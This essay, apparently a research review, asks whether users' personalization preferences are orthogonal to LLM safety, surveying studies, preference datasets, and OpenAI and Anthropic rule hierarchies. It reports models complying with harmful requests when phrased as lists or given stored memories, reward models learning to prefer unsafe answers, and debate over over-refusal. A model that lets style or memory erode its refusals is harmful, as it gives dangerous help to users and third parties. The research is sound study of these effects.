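# Are Most Personalization Preferences Orthogonal to Safety?

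## What does it mean for a preference to be orthogonal to safety?

Large language models leave training with one default way of answering everyone. Personalization changes a model's behaviour to fit a single user, for example by adjusting the length and formality of its answers, how much knowledge they assume, and which facts about the user they take into account. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) notes that personalization is now a standard feature of services with hundreds of millions of users. The same models also go through safety training, which teaches them to decline certain requests and attach warnings to certain answers. Personalizing a model may or may not interfere with these restraints.

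A preference is orthogonal to safety if satisfying it doesn't affect how safe the answers are. The term comes from geometry, where two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, so moving along one makes no progress along the other. People commonly assume that a preference for bullet points is orthogonal to safety because it only changes how an answer looks, while a preference for answers without warnings conflicts with safety because a missing warning about mixing two medicines could put someone in hospital. Most preferences seem to resemble the one for bullet points, so on this view developers can allow most personalization freely and handle the few conflicting preferences separately.

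The claim that most personalization preferences are orthogonal to safety is plausible, and much product design already depends on it. But "orthogonal" has at least three meanings here and "most" has at least four, and evidence that supports the claim under one meaning can provide no support under another.

### Ways of personalizing a model

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines personalized alignment as adapting a model's outputs to an individual user. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In a personalized model, that probability also depends on the user. Personalization methods differ in where they introduce information about the user.

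The easiest way to personalize a model is to give it text about the user. Most deployed systems put a description of the user, or the user's instructions, into the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts. ChatGPT has settings for brevity, tone, formatting and emoji, which OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* presents as a way to adjust the "vibe" while keeping the same capabilities. The user who prefers bullet points would set that preference there. Stored memory also works through text. The system saves facts from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the prompt when a new request arrives. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) tested five such memory systems, each of which retrieved three memories per request.

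Activation steering acts directly on a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) rather than through text. While the model is writing, the operator adds a fixed vector to these activations, which pushes the answers towards a trait such as warmth or brevity. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a benchmark for style personalization, classes activation steering among the methods that act during generation and leave the model's weights unchanged.

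Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Training a whole model for each user would cost far too much, so developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices, called adapters, and keeps the rest of the model fixed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites a serving system that runs thousands of these adapters on one graphics processor. Other designs combine the approaches. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues learned a short sequence of vectors for each user from that user's past ratings, placed it before the prompt, and trained the shared weights at the same time.

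Another method personalizes the reward model, which scores how much people would like an answer and whose scores guide training. A personalized reward model scores the same answer differently for different users. Gârbacea describes versions that split the score into a universal part and a user-specific part. This split reflects the orthogonality claim, since safety would belong in the universal part and taste in the user-specific part, provided the two can be separated.

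### Measuring safety

The most common measure starts from refusals. A refusal is the model's declining, wholly or partly, to do what someone asked. Researchers assemble a set of harmful test requests, collect the model's answers, and have a judge (usually another language model) mark each answer safe or unsafe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning damages refusals, gives the standard formula:

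harmful-compliance rate = (requests whose answers the judge marks unsafe) ÷ (all harmful requests in the test)

Most papers call this the attack success rate (ASR), even when there is no attack. It should be close to zero for a safety-trained model, but it depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o without any memory of the user scored 14.5% on the eight harm categories that Guo and colleagues used.

Judges also differ in what they measure. The judge Guo and colleagues used flags an answer if it accepts the premise uncritically, follows the instruction and supplies details someone could act on. Other researchers ask a judge for a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 and report the average. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and differences within one paper that uses a single judge are more informative. An unsafe rate also doesn't measure how severe the unsafe answers are. In *Who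 Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate of seven top-level categories (18.27%) but the highest rate of highly actionable violations (13.28%).

None of this applies to the no-warnings user, who may never send a harmful request. For that user, the relevant measures are how often answers include a caveat (a warning, disclaimer or statement of uncertainty) where one is needed, and whether the advice is accurate. In PRISM-X, 530 people from 52 countries compared models and preferred the ones fine-tuned on users' ratings, but those models had also become more sycophantic (readier to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy). A study that reports only the harmful-compliance rate would miss this, because a model can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still tell someone that a ruinous investment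 plan is excellent.

### Three senses of orthogonality

A preference is orthogonal by content if, as stated, it asks for nothing that a safety rule restricts. Checking this requires no experiment, only a list of rules such as the one OpenAI publishes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults such as tone, depth and format, which they can. A preference for bullet points clearly concerns a default. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of personal assistants, similarly separates interaction preferences, such as tone and verbosity, from preferences about the substance of what the assistant produces. A preference for no warnings doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a warning is part of both how the assistant speaks and what information it gives.

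A preference is orthogonal in behaviour if satisfying it leaves measured safety unchanged, within a stated margin, for every class of request. This is an empirical matter. For a preference *p* and a class of harmful requests *c*, such as requests about self-harm or about fraud, define

effect of *p* on *c* = harmful-compliance rate on *c* with *p* − harmful-compliance rate on *c* without *p*

and require the effect to be small in every class. The same subtraction works for caveats or for accuracy. The margin needs to be explicit because no experiment can show an effect of exactly zero, and small tests cannot show very much. Suppose a class contains 100 test requests and the model answers about 10% of them harmfully. Chance alone can then move the measured difference by roughly 8 points in either direction, at the usual 95% level. To support a margin of 2 points, the test would need around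 1,700 requests in each class. (Running identical requests with and without the preference brings that number down, because most of the paired answers will agree.) A study that finds "no significant effect" in a class of 100 has left room for a rather large one.

A preference is orthogonal in parameters if the weight change that satisfies it has almost no component along the directions on which safety depends. Researchers can measure this as the share of the change's squared length that lies along those directions, from 0 for a perfectly orthogonal change to 1 for one that lies entirely within them. This definition assumes that such directions exist. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) looked for them in five open models and found none that served safety without also serving general learning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al.,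 2026) argues that even a weight change that starts out orthogonal tends to curve towards the safety-relevant directions as training continues.

The three are separate properties. A preference that asks for nothing unsafe can still lead a model to behave unsafely, and one that causes no unsafe behavior can still affect the model's safety mechanisms.

A preference can be orthogonal to safety in content and still affect how safely a model behaves. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and split each into a style pattern ("create a list of") and a harmful core ("chemical warfare agents"). They then sent both the full request and the bare core to 36 models. Thirty-two of the models complied more often with the full requests. Mistral Nemo, for example, refused the core but complied when it was phrased as a request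 for a list. This comparison may be skewed because a bare noun phrase is hardly a request and gives a model less to comply with, but the effect persisted in a controlled experiment with synthetic style patterns. A user's preference for bullet points may therefore make a model slightly less safe, even though no safety rule restricts lists.

Orthogonality in behaviour also does not imply orthogonality in parameters. In a simplified example, a model computes a danger score for each request and refuses whenever the score is above zero. Every request in the test set scores 5. Fine-tuning the model for brevity lowers every score by 3. The model still refuses every request, so the test measures no effect in any class, but the weight change has removed more than half of the safety margin. If fine-tuning for informality also lowers every score by 3, the model passes the behavioural test with either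 preference alone, but with both the scores fall to −1 and it stops refusing. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows why passing the test with one preference at a time is weak evidence that a model will stay safe for a user who has several.

Conversely, a preference can be orthogonal to safety in parameters but not in behaviour. A preference satisfied through the prompt or through memory changes no weights, so it is orthogonal in parameters by default. Yet in experiments by Guo and colleagues, harmless memories about a user's life raised harmful-compliance rates by between 15.8% and 243.7% relative to the same models without memory. A preference can also fail the content test while passing the behavioural one. If a user writes "never refuse me anything" in the settings of a model that ignores the line, the content of the request conflicts with safety rules, but measured safety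 does not change.

### How averages hide an effect

The behavioural definition requires a small effect in every class because an average can hide a large effect in one of them. Suppose a test has eight harm categories of equal size, and a preference raises the harmful-compliance rate by 16 points in one category and has no effect in the other seven. The average effect over all harmful requests is 16 ÷ 8 = 2 points, which many readers would attribute to noise. If harmful requests make up 1% of real traffic and are spread evenly over the eight categories, the effect over all traffic is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 points, or one extra harmful answer in every 5,000 requests.

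| Requests counted | Effect of the preference |
|---|---|
| The affected category | 16 points |
| All harmful requests | 2 points |
| All traffic, 1% of it harmful | 0.02 points |

All three figures describe the same preference. Someone could cite the 0.02 percentage point increase as evidence that the preference is orthogonal to safety, but for a service with 100 million requests a day, that increase is 20,000 more harmful answers daily, all in one category.

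The 1% is an assumption. For a rough comparison, *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared chatbot conversations, found toxic user content in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection method. Toxic there mostly means rude or abusive, not requesting something dangerous, and people do not share their conversations at random. If harmful requests made up 8% of traffic, the last figure in the table would rise to 0.16 points and still look negligible.

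The same pattern appears in real data. In one of the milder results from Guo and colleagues, a memory system called Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's average rate from 23.1% to 26.8%. The rate for financial crime and advice more than doubled, from 6.0% to 14.2%, which the average alone would not reveal. The rate for sexual content rose from 34.0% to 41.4%, abuse hardly changed, and privacy improved from 8.0% to 5.6%. The average increase was 3.7 percentage points, which is the 15.8% relative increase at the bottom of the range above. These memories were facts about users' lives rather than matters of taste, so the results are not evidence that the bullet-point user's preference in particular affects safety.

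*Who Judges the Judges?* gives another reason to look at each class separately. It found that both unsafe rates and the ranking of the models varied by category, so a model with a good overall score could be among the weaker ones on a particular kind of harm.

Choosing the classes is a matter of judgement. A tester can always divide them more finely, and with enough tiny classes some will show a large effect by chance. A class can also cut across topics. Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on lists made it more vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as lists, a class that no ordinary table of harm categories would include. A claim of orthogonality in behaviour therefore holds only for the classes that someone has tested.

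### What "most" counts

"Most personalization preferences are orthogonal to safety" can mean that most preference dimensions are, where a dimension is one respect in which users differ, such as length or format. Spohn and colleagues treat each stylistic dimension as an axis with two ends, neither better than the other, which is sensible for elaborate versus terse. But whoever writes the list decides how many dimensions there are. Gârbacea lists six things that are clearly appropriate to personalize and counts style as one of them. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a system that gives chatbots different response styles, divides style into eight settings: register, structure, density, warmth, explanation, jargon, certainty and emoji. Replacing the one entry with these eight raises the share of harmless dimensions without changing anything for users. Certainty also may not be orthogonal to safety, because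 a user who turns it up is asking for fewer statements of doubt, which is partway to asking for no warnings.

"Most" can also refer to users, so that the claim is that most users have no preference that conflicts with safety. This is a much stronger claim, because each user has several preferences. If one preference in ten conflicted with safety, and every user held five of them independently, then 41% of users would have at least one that conflicts (1 − 0.9⁵). These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that the claim can hold for a large majority of preferences and only a slim majority of users.

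The claim can also mean that preferences don't affect safety on most requests, but this is nearly trivial. Ordinary requests are largely for emails, code and recipes, which a model has no reason to refuse. Even a preference that eliminated refusals would leave the great majority of answers as safe as before.

Finally, it can mean that most of the harm connected with personalization comes from the few preferences that openly conflict with safety. Safety teams care about harm, which does not depend only on the number of requests. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental-health experts about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. A preference that made those responses worse would not be justified by the large number of harmless requests, such as those for recipes.

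The version worth testing uses the behavioural sense and counts dimensions. It is the claim that, for most dimensions along which users differ, satisfying the preference changes harmful compliance, caveats and accuracy by no more than a stated margin in every tested class of request. Evidence could refute this version of the view that conflict is localized. It is roughly the weakest version that would let a developer approve a whole dimension without further checks.

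### Who relies on the claim

The position comes from the 2024 article by Kirk and colleagues and an earlier preprint, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), which already proposed three tiers of restrictions. In the 2024 version, the law sets the outermost limits and rules out content such as incitement to genocide, whatever a user prefers. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own limits, so one may permit political jokes that another forbids. A lower tier cannot override a higher one. Users decide whatever remains, and Kirk and colleagues suggest giving them "complete freedom" over attributes such as reading complexity, style and what the model remembers, because these make a model more useful "while creating few risks to others". The reasoning draws partly on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which they cite and which holds that people should be free to run their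 own affairs as long as they injure nobody else.

Kirk and colleagues support their remark about few risks by observing that users can already format their prompts as they please, within the terms of service. That was reasonable in 2024, but two of the freedoms they name have since turned out to be less harmless than they seemed: memory in experiments by Guo and colleagues, and formatting in experiments by Xiao and colleagues. Kirk and colleagues did recognize that personalization in general carries risks. Their article centers on a taxonomy of nine benefits and eleven risks, including dependency and polarization. Bertie Vidgen, one of the co-authors, told the Oxford Internet Institute that personalized models look like an obvious win but that this is true "only up to a point".

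Gârbacea makes the fullest recent case. She argues that developers usually train models on the pooled judgements of many annotators, which fits the models to an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like nuanced caveats, the model learns to be direct and serves the other 40% badly. Giving each user their preferred style would help the minority and, she argues, leave the majority no worse off. She also cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized text tasks.

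She calls her position bounded personalization because safety limits what can be personalized. Users may decide behaviours that mainly affect themselves, such as style, tone, verbosity, format, expertise calibration and language register. Value-laden subjects and vulnerable users call for safeguards. Behaviours that affect other people, or that bear on factual accuracy or safety-critical information, must be the same for everyone. Critics say that a different model for every user would leave no shared standard to audit. She replies that personalization and a shared standard are compatible, because a system can vary its style and emphasis while its commitments to accuracy and safety stay constant.

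That reply needs orthogonality in behaviour, meaning that the constant part must stay constant while the style varies. The paper only classifies preferences by content. Gârbacea does ask for red teams, groups that deliberately try to break a system, to check whether personalization creates weaknesses that could harm third parties, so she treats the question as at least partly open. Her own example also shows how hard the boundary is to draw. She treats a caveat as a matter of taste in the 60/40 case, but includes safety-critical information in her list of what must stay universal. A warning about a drug interaction is both a caveat and safety-critical information, so the user who wants no warnings can cite the 60/40 case against the list.

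Companies also rely on this claim, though less explicitly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, aims to maximize users' ability to customize the tool "to the extent it is safe and feasible". On a help page about ChatGPT's selectable personalities, which range from professional to cynical, OpenAI tells users that changing the personality does not change the safety rules the model follows. Read literally, this means that the rules are the same under every personality, not that a cynical ChatGPT follows them as reliably as a professional one. On reliability, OpenAI concedes in its account of the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully match the document and that training can generalize in ways it did not intend.

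*PersonaFactory* puts the same assumption into a prompt. Its style instructions end with a priority order that puts the user's explicit wishes about format, length, tone or language first, content rules, correctness and safety second, and the assigned style last. This order determines what the model should do when it detects a conflict between style and safety, but it doesn't help in a case like Mistral Nemo's, where the request for a list seems to have made the model comply without any visible conflict to resolve.

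*Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, raises a different objection. It rejects the idea of one safety standard for all users, which bounded personalization assumes. Guidance on medication dosage may be appropriate for one person and dangerous for another, depending on their background and circumstances. The survey cites an evaluation across seven sensitive domains in which giving models information about the user improved safety scores by 43.2%. If this view is right, some personalization is welcome precisely because it is not orthogonal to safety. The measurements would also have to change, since a harmful-compliance rate computed over a fixed set of requests ignores who is asking. The same terse, bulleted answer about paracetamol doses may suit a nurse on a ward but be wrong for a teenager who has just written about wanting to die.

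## What do people want personalized, and how much of it concerns safety?

Researchers can derive a list of preferences from people's choices instead of writing one themselves. Many datasets record a prompt, two answers to it, and which answer a person preferred. If people tend to choose answers with headings and reject answers with warnings, both features belong on the list, and the size of each effect indicates how much people care about that feature.

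### What annotators disagree about

Personalization is useful only where people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined disagreement in two datasets where several people judged each pair of answers. Leaving aside ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements, which developers usually treat as noise, and sorted the causes into ten categories, seven of which appear here.

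| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety-based refusals | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

(One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.)

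These figures support the view that conflict is localized about as strongly as any. Verbosity played a part in about 40% of disagreements, while the choice between complying and refusing played a part in about 5%. In MultiPref, people disagreed more often about how a model should refuse, which a developer could perhaps personalize while still refusing. But those annotators never saw a compliant answer, and some might have preferred one. The samples were also small, with 100 disagreements per dataset used to build the categories and 50 more to check that the labelers agreed, so the 5% represents only a handful of cases.

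### Extracting preferences from choices

Sorting disagreements by hand is slow, and the categories depend on what the readers notice. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds features without anyone naming them in advance. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because people may choose between those answers mainly by correctness.

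They first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the answers differ, but in a form that people can't read. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.

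A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description by marking which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, they estimate how well each feature predicts people's choices:

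Pr(first answer wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here *z* is the value of the feature, *ℓ* is the difference in word count, and σ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice when length is held constant. To make β easier to interpret, they convert it into a change in win rate, which is an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature minus its chance when the other answer has more. The order of the answers is random, so a change of −31 points means that answers with more of the feature win roughly 34.5% of the time and the other answers win 65.5%.

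The features seem to capture much of what drives people's choices. On average, they achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. One dataset includes annotators' explanations, and 60.4% of these matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

### Formatting and refusals

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors enter any prompt they like, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote. HH-RLHF is a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Movva and colleagues found these effects, among others:

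| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Cautious framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
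| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |

The localized view holds up well when we count dimensions. The October 2025 version of Movva and colleagues' paper, which includes the full tables, lists 22 LMArena features with reliable descriptions. Five plainly concern refusals, sexual content or disclaimers. Another four touch on safety or accuracy less directly, such as by mentioning caveats or a model's claim that it can generate images. The remaining 13, or 59%, concern things like terseness, lists and small talk. Most of the dimensions are therefore orthogonal to safety in content, even if the four indirect ones are counted as safety-related.

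The localized view is weaker when the dimensions are weighted by how much voters care about them. According to Movva and colleagues, three of the five features with the largest effects are potentially unsafe, and the dislike of refusals is the largest effect. Multiplying each effect by how often the feature occurs gives a rough measure of its influence across all votes. Markdown ranks first at 8.6, but refusing (5.0) and cautious framing (4.6) also have considerable influence.

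LMArena voters favored answers that engaged with harmful requests, but HH-RLHF annotators penalized them. Both groups disliked hedging. Other preferences also reverse between datasets. LMArena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, while a dislike of it is the strongest effect in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. How much of what people want conflicts with safety therefore depends on who is choosing and in what setting, so a figure from LMArena doesn't describe users in general.

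### Relabeling unsafe votes

If a few examples contain most of the conflict with safety, correcting them should make a model safer without changing much else. Movva and colleagues tested this on LMArena. They swapped the winning and losing answers in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was most active, so that the refusal won. They then trained a small reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, on the original and the corrected votes.

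Accuracy on the safety portion of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The paper's abstract reports this gain of 37 percentage points as 37%. The starting accuracy was below the 25% that random guessing would score, so the original votes had taught the reward model to favor unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including math and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

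This supports the localized view, because one feature was enough to find many of the harmful votes and correcting them had no measurable downside. However, the corrected model still chose wrongly more than half the time. The experiment also changed votes about refusals and then measured everything else. To test whether formatting is orthogonal to safety, researchers would need to change votes about formatting and then measure safety.

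The swapped votes also changed LMArena's ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A developer who chooses between models using the original ranking is partly rewarding compliance with requests that a model should refuse.

### Personalizing only the chosen features

An average effect doesn't show whether people differ, and personalization is needed only where they do. Movva and colleagues studied these differences using Community Alignment, a dataset with many votes from each annotator. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected its 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026).

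Movva and colleagues let β vary between annotators and estimated its spread around the average. The most divisive preference was for prose over lists. Its average weight was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. They estimated that 18% of annotators preferred prose. The five most divisive features also included an emphasis on environmental sustainability and a preference for cultural or spiritual reflections over practical details, both of which varied with annotators' politics.

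Movva and colleagues then personalized a single feature, the use of prose versus lists. They started with a model of everyone's preferences and used up to 16 of a person's conversations to adjust that person's weight on this feature, leaving every other weight at its shared value. This improved predictions of the person's remaining choices by up to 1.1% on AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks the preferred answer above the other. The gain is small, but the method gives developers a practical way to personalize formatting without also personalizing politics. Movva and colleagues say that personalizing formatting poses few risks. This is a judgement about the content of the feature, as they tested how well the model predicted votes and not how safely a personalized model would answer.

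### Limits of inferring preferences from votes

All of these effects are correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. They control for length, but a refusal also lacks the content the user asked for. The description "refuses user's request" is also imprecise, since the feature is active in 16% of pairs but a language-model judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to a causal estimate by using the randomness in how models generate text. The same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. The data came from two public collections of chatbot logs, restricted to prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed follow-up messages dropping by about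 3 to 17 points after a refusal, and six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, while GPT-4.1-mini showed almost none. Refusals seem to discourage some users from continuing, but how much depends on the model and its users.

A vote against a refusal may also be a fair objection to over-refusal. Movva and colleagues describe the strongest cases as correct refusals of toxic requests, but the four examples they print are all requests for fiction. One is for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Another continues a story that implies sex with an animal. Reasonable people could object to refusing the first and not the second, and none of the four is a request for help with fraud or violence. But the reward model's score of 8.9% on a separate safety test shows that training on such votes can produce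 a much broader preference for unsafe answers, whether or not each vote was reasonable.

Some voters may object more to how a model refuses than to the limit itself. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that participants consistently reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's intent accounted for only 0.04%. Developers might therefore satisfy part of the demand for fewer refusals by refusing more gracefully, although partially answering a dangerous request has its own risks.

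Researchers can also only detect preferences about things that vary between the answers annotators see. None of the 31 features from Community Alignment concerns refusals, but its annotators may still have cared about them. Its answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values. PRISM's annotators received the same instructions but saw answers from 21 models, which differed much more in whether they engaged with the prompt. In PRISM, giving an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement raised the win rate by 44 points.

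The same problem hides preferences about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found that the values in 21 models' English answers matched only 41% of respondents' preferences. A grieving person who would like a religious answer can't vote for one if every model gives a secular one. Any count of harmless dimensions, including the 59% for LMArena, therefore leaves out preferences for answers the models didn't offer.

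These data also don't measure how many users want fewer refusals. Movva and colleagues estimated individual differences only on Community Alignment, where refusals don't appear as a feature. LMArena's 31-point effect could come from nearly all voters or from a minority who send most of the risky prompts. If it comes from a minority, most users might have no preference that conflicts with safety, despite the large average effect.

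### What users ask for and what systems store

Custom instructions, which tell a model how to behave in every future conversation, would be better evidence of standing preferences than choices between two answers. But *Offscript* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how people use them. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) collected instructions that users had shared in four Reddit communities and identified ten recurring challenges in specifying how a model should find and present knowledge. Such requests bear more directly on accuracy than a preference for bullet points does. However, people who post their instructions on Reddit are probably unusually engaged, so we can't estimate from this collection what share of all users want fewer warnings.

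ChatGPT's style settings are weaker evidence, because they reflect what OpenAI chooses to offer. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* lists the four settings added in December 2025. None of them concerns refusals, so we can't use the menu to estimate how many users want fewer refusals.

Stored memories are better documented, and ChatGPT saves most of them automatically. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries donated by users and found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

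Memory entries also often contain personal information rather than formatting preferences. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of entries, mostly about the user's desires and goals, and health information in the memories of 35% of participants. One entry recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and financial constraints. That could change how a model answers a medical question, even though it isn't a preference. A system that personalizes from memory therefore often adapts to facts about users' lives that they never asked it to use.

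People may want less personalization than they get. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked annotators which facts about a user should influence the answer to a given prompt. Language models marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than people did. Even when a model received relevant facts, people judged its personalized answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases. Some inferred facts were also doubtful, such as that a user was learning French, which was based on a single translation request.

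People can have more preferences about an assistant that acts as well as answers. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes 14 attributes of an agent's behavior that people may want to personalize, including how much it does on its own and whether it asks for confirmation. Its four simulated users, modeled on television characters, wanted different settings at work and in personal life for 18 of 56 combinations of user and attribute. This result doesn't show how common such preferences are among real people. A request to stop asking for confirmation can sound like a request for brevity, but following it can remove the user's chance to stop a mistaken payment or message.

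## What happens when users want restricted content or fewer caveats?

If conflict between personalization and safety is localized, it should come mainly from users who want content that a model declines to produce by default and users who want answers without warnings. LMArena's voters disliked both refusals and disclaimers, so there is demand for both changes. But each preference covers several requests, and some of these conflict with safety far less than others.

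### Who can change which rules

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish rules about what users may adjust. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of its rules on October 29, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and explains that every rule still has an authority level. Only OpenAI can issue rules at the highest level, called root. Users can override user-level principles by explicitly asking. Guidelines are weaker, and users can override them just by implying that they want something different. Developers who build products on the models rank between OpenAI and users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and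 users direct the model's work within both sets of limits.

OpenAI says the model should generally oblige a user who asks for a roast, despite a low-level policy against being abusive. If a user asks for help making a bomb, it should refuse whatever else the user or developer has written. Mowshowitz found that the red lines, the strictest prohibitions, hadn't changed. In OpenAI's October 2025 text, they include weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material.

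Anthropic's rules have a similar structure. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lets users ask for crude language or harsh feedback. Users can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. Operators, the businesses that build on Claude, can allow more, such as violent scenes in a fiction-writing app, and can extend their own permissions to their users. Nobody can unlock the hard constraints, which include a ban on meaningful help with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026). Operators also cannot override some protections, such as Claude pointing a user to emergency services when a life is in danger.

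Whether OpenAI satisfies a preference also depends on the user's age. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by August 2026 OpenAI was moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a restricted service, also called ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI has therefore decided not to satisfy a 15-year-old's preference for a flirtatious chatbot.

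All of these rules sort preferences by content, but models might not follow them. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, October 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, had found that the promised teen guardrails weren't working as described.

### OpenAI's plan for adult content

The case for letting adults have written erotica is fairly strong. It is legal in many countries and mostly private, and the harm principle behind bounded personalization seems to allow it. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults, in line with the company's principle to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI first planned to launch the feature that December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the plan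 indefinitely, as the Financial Times reported and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) recounts.

One reason was that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When they used datasets that included sexual material, the models also generated illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which the engineers struggled to filter out. This is a problem for the localized view, because training on lawful erotica apparently made illegal material more likely, even though a written rule can separate the two in one sentence. But the evidence is thin. The Next Web gives no rates, and OpenAI might have solved the problem with more time.

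The age check was another problem. OpenAI planned to predict users' ages instead of requiring identity documents. The Next Web puts the error rate in internal tests at about 10% of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system misidentified about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT has 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, 12 million minors a week would pass as adults. OpenAI could set a stricter threshold, but it would then treat more adults as children. ChatGPT for Teens also depends on identifying minors, but a minor the system misses there gets the ordinary ChatGPT, whereas adult mode would have given that minor access to explicit content.

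OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, and even a perfect age check would not have resolved their objections. They warned that sexual conversations could lead users into unhealthy emotional attachments, and one feared that ChatGPT would become a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Investors complained that the feature put the company's reputation at risk for little gain.

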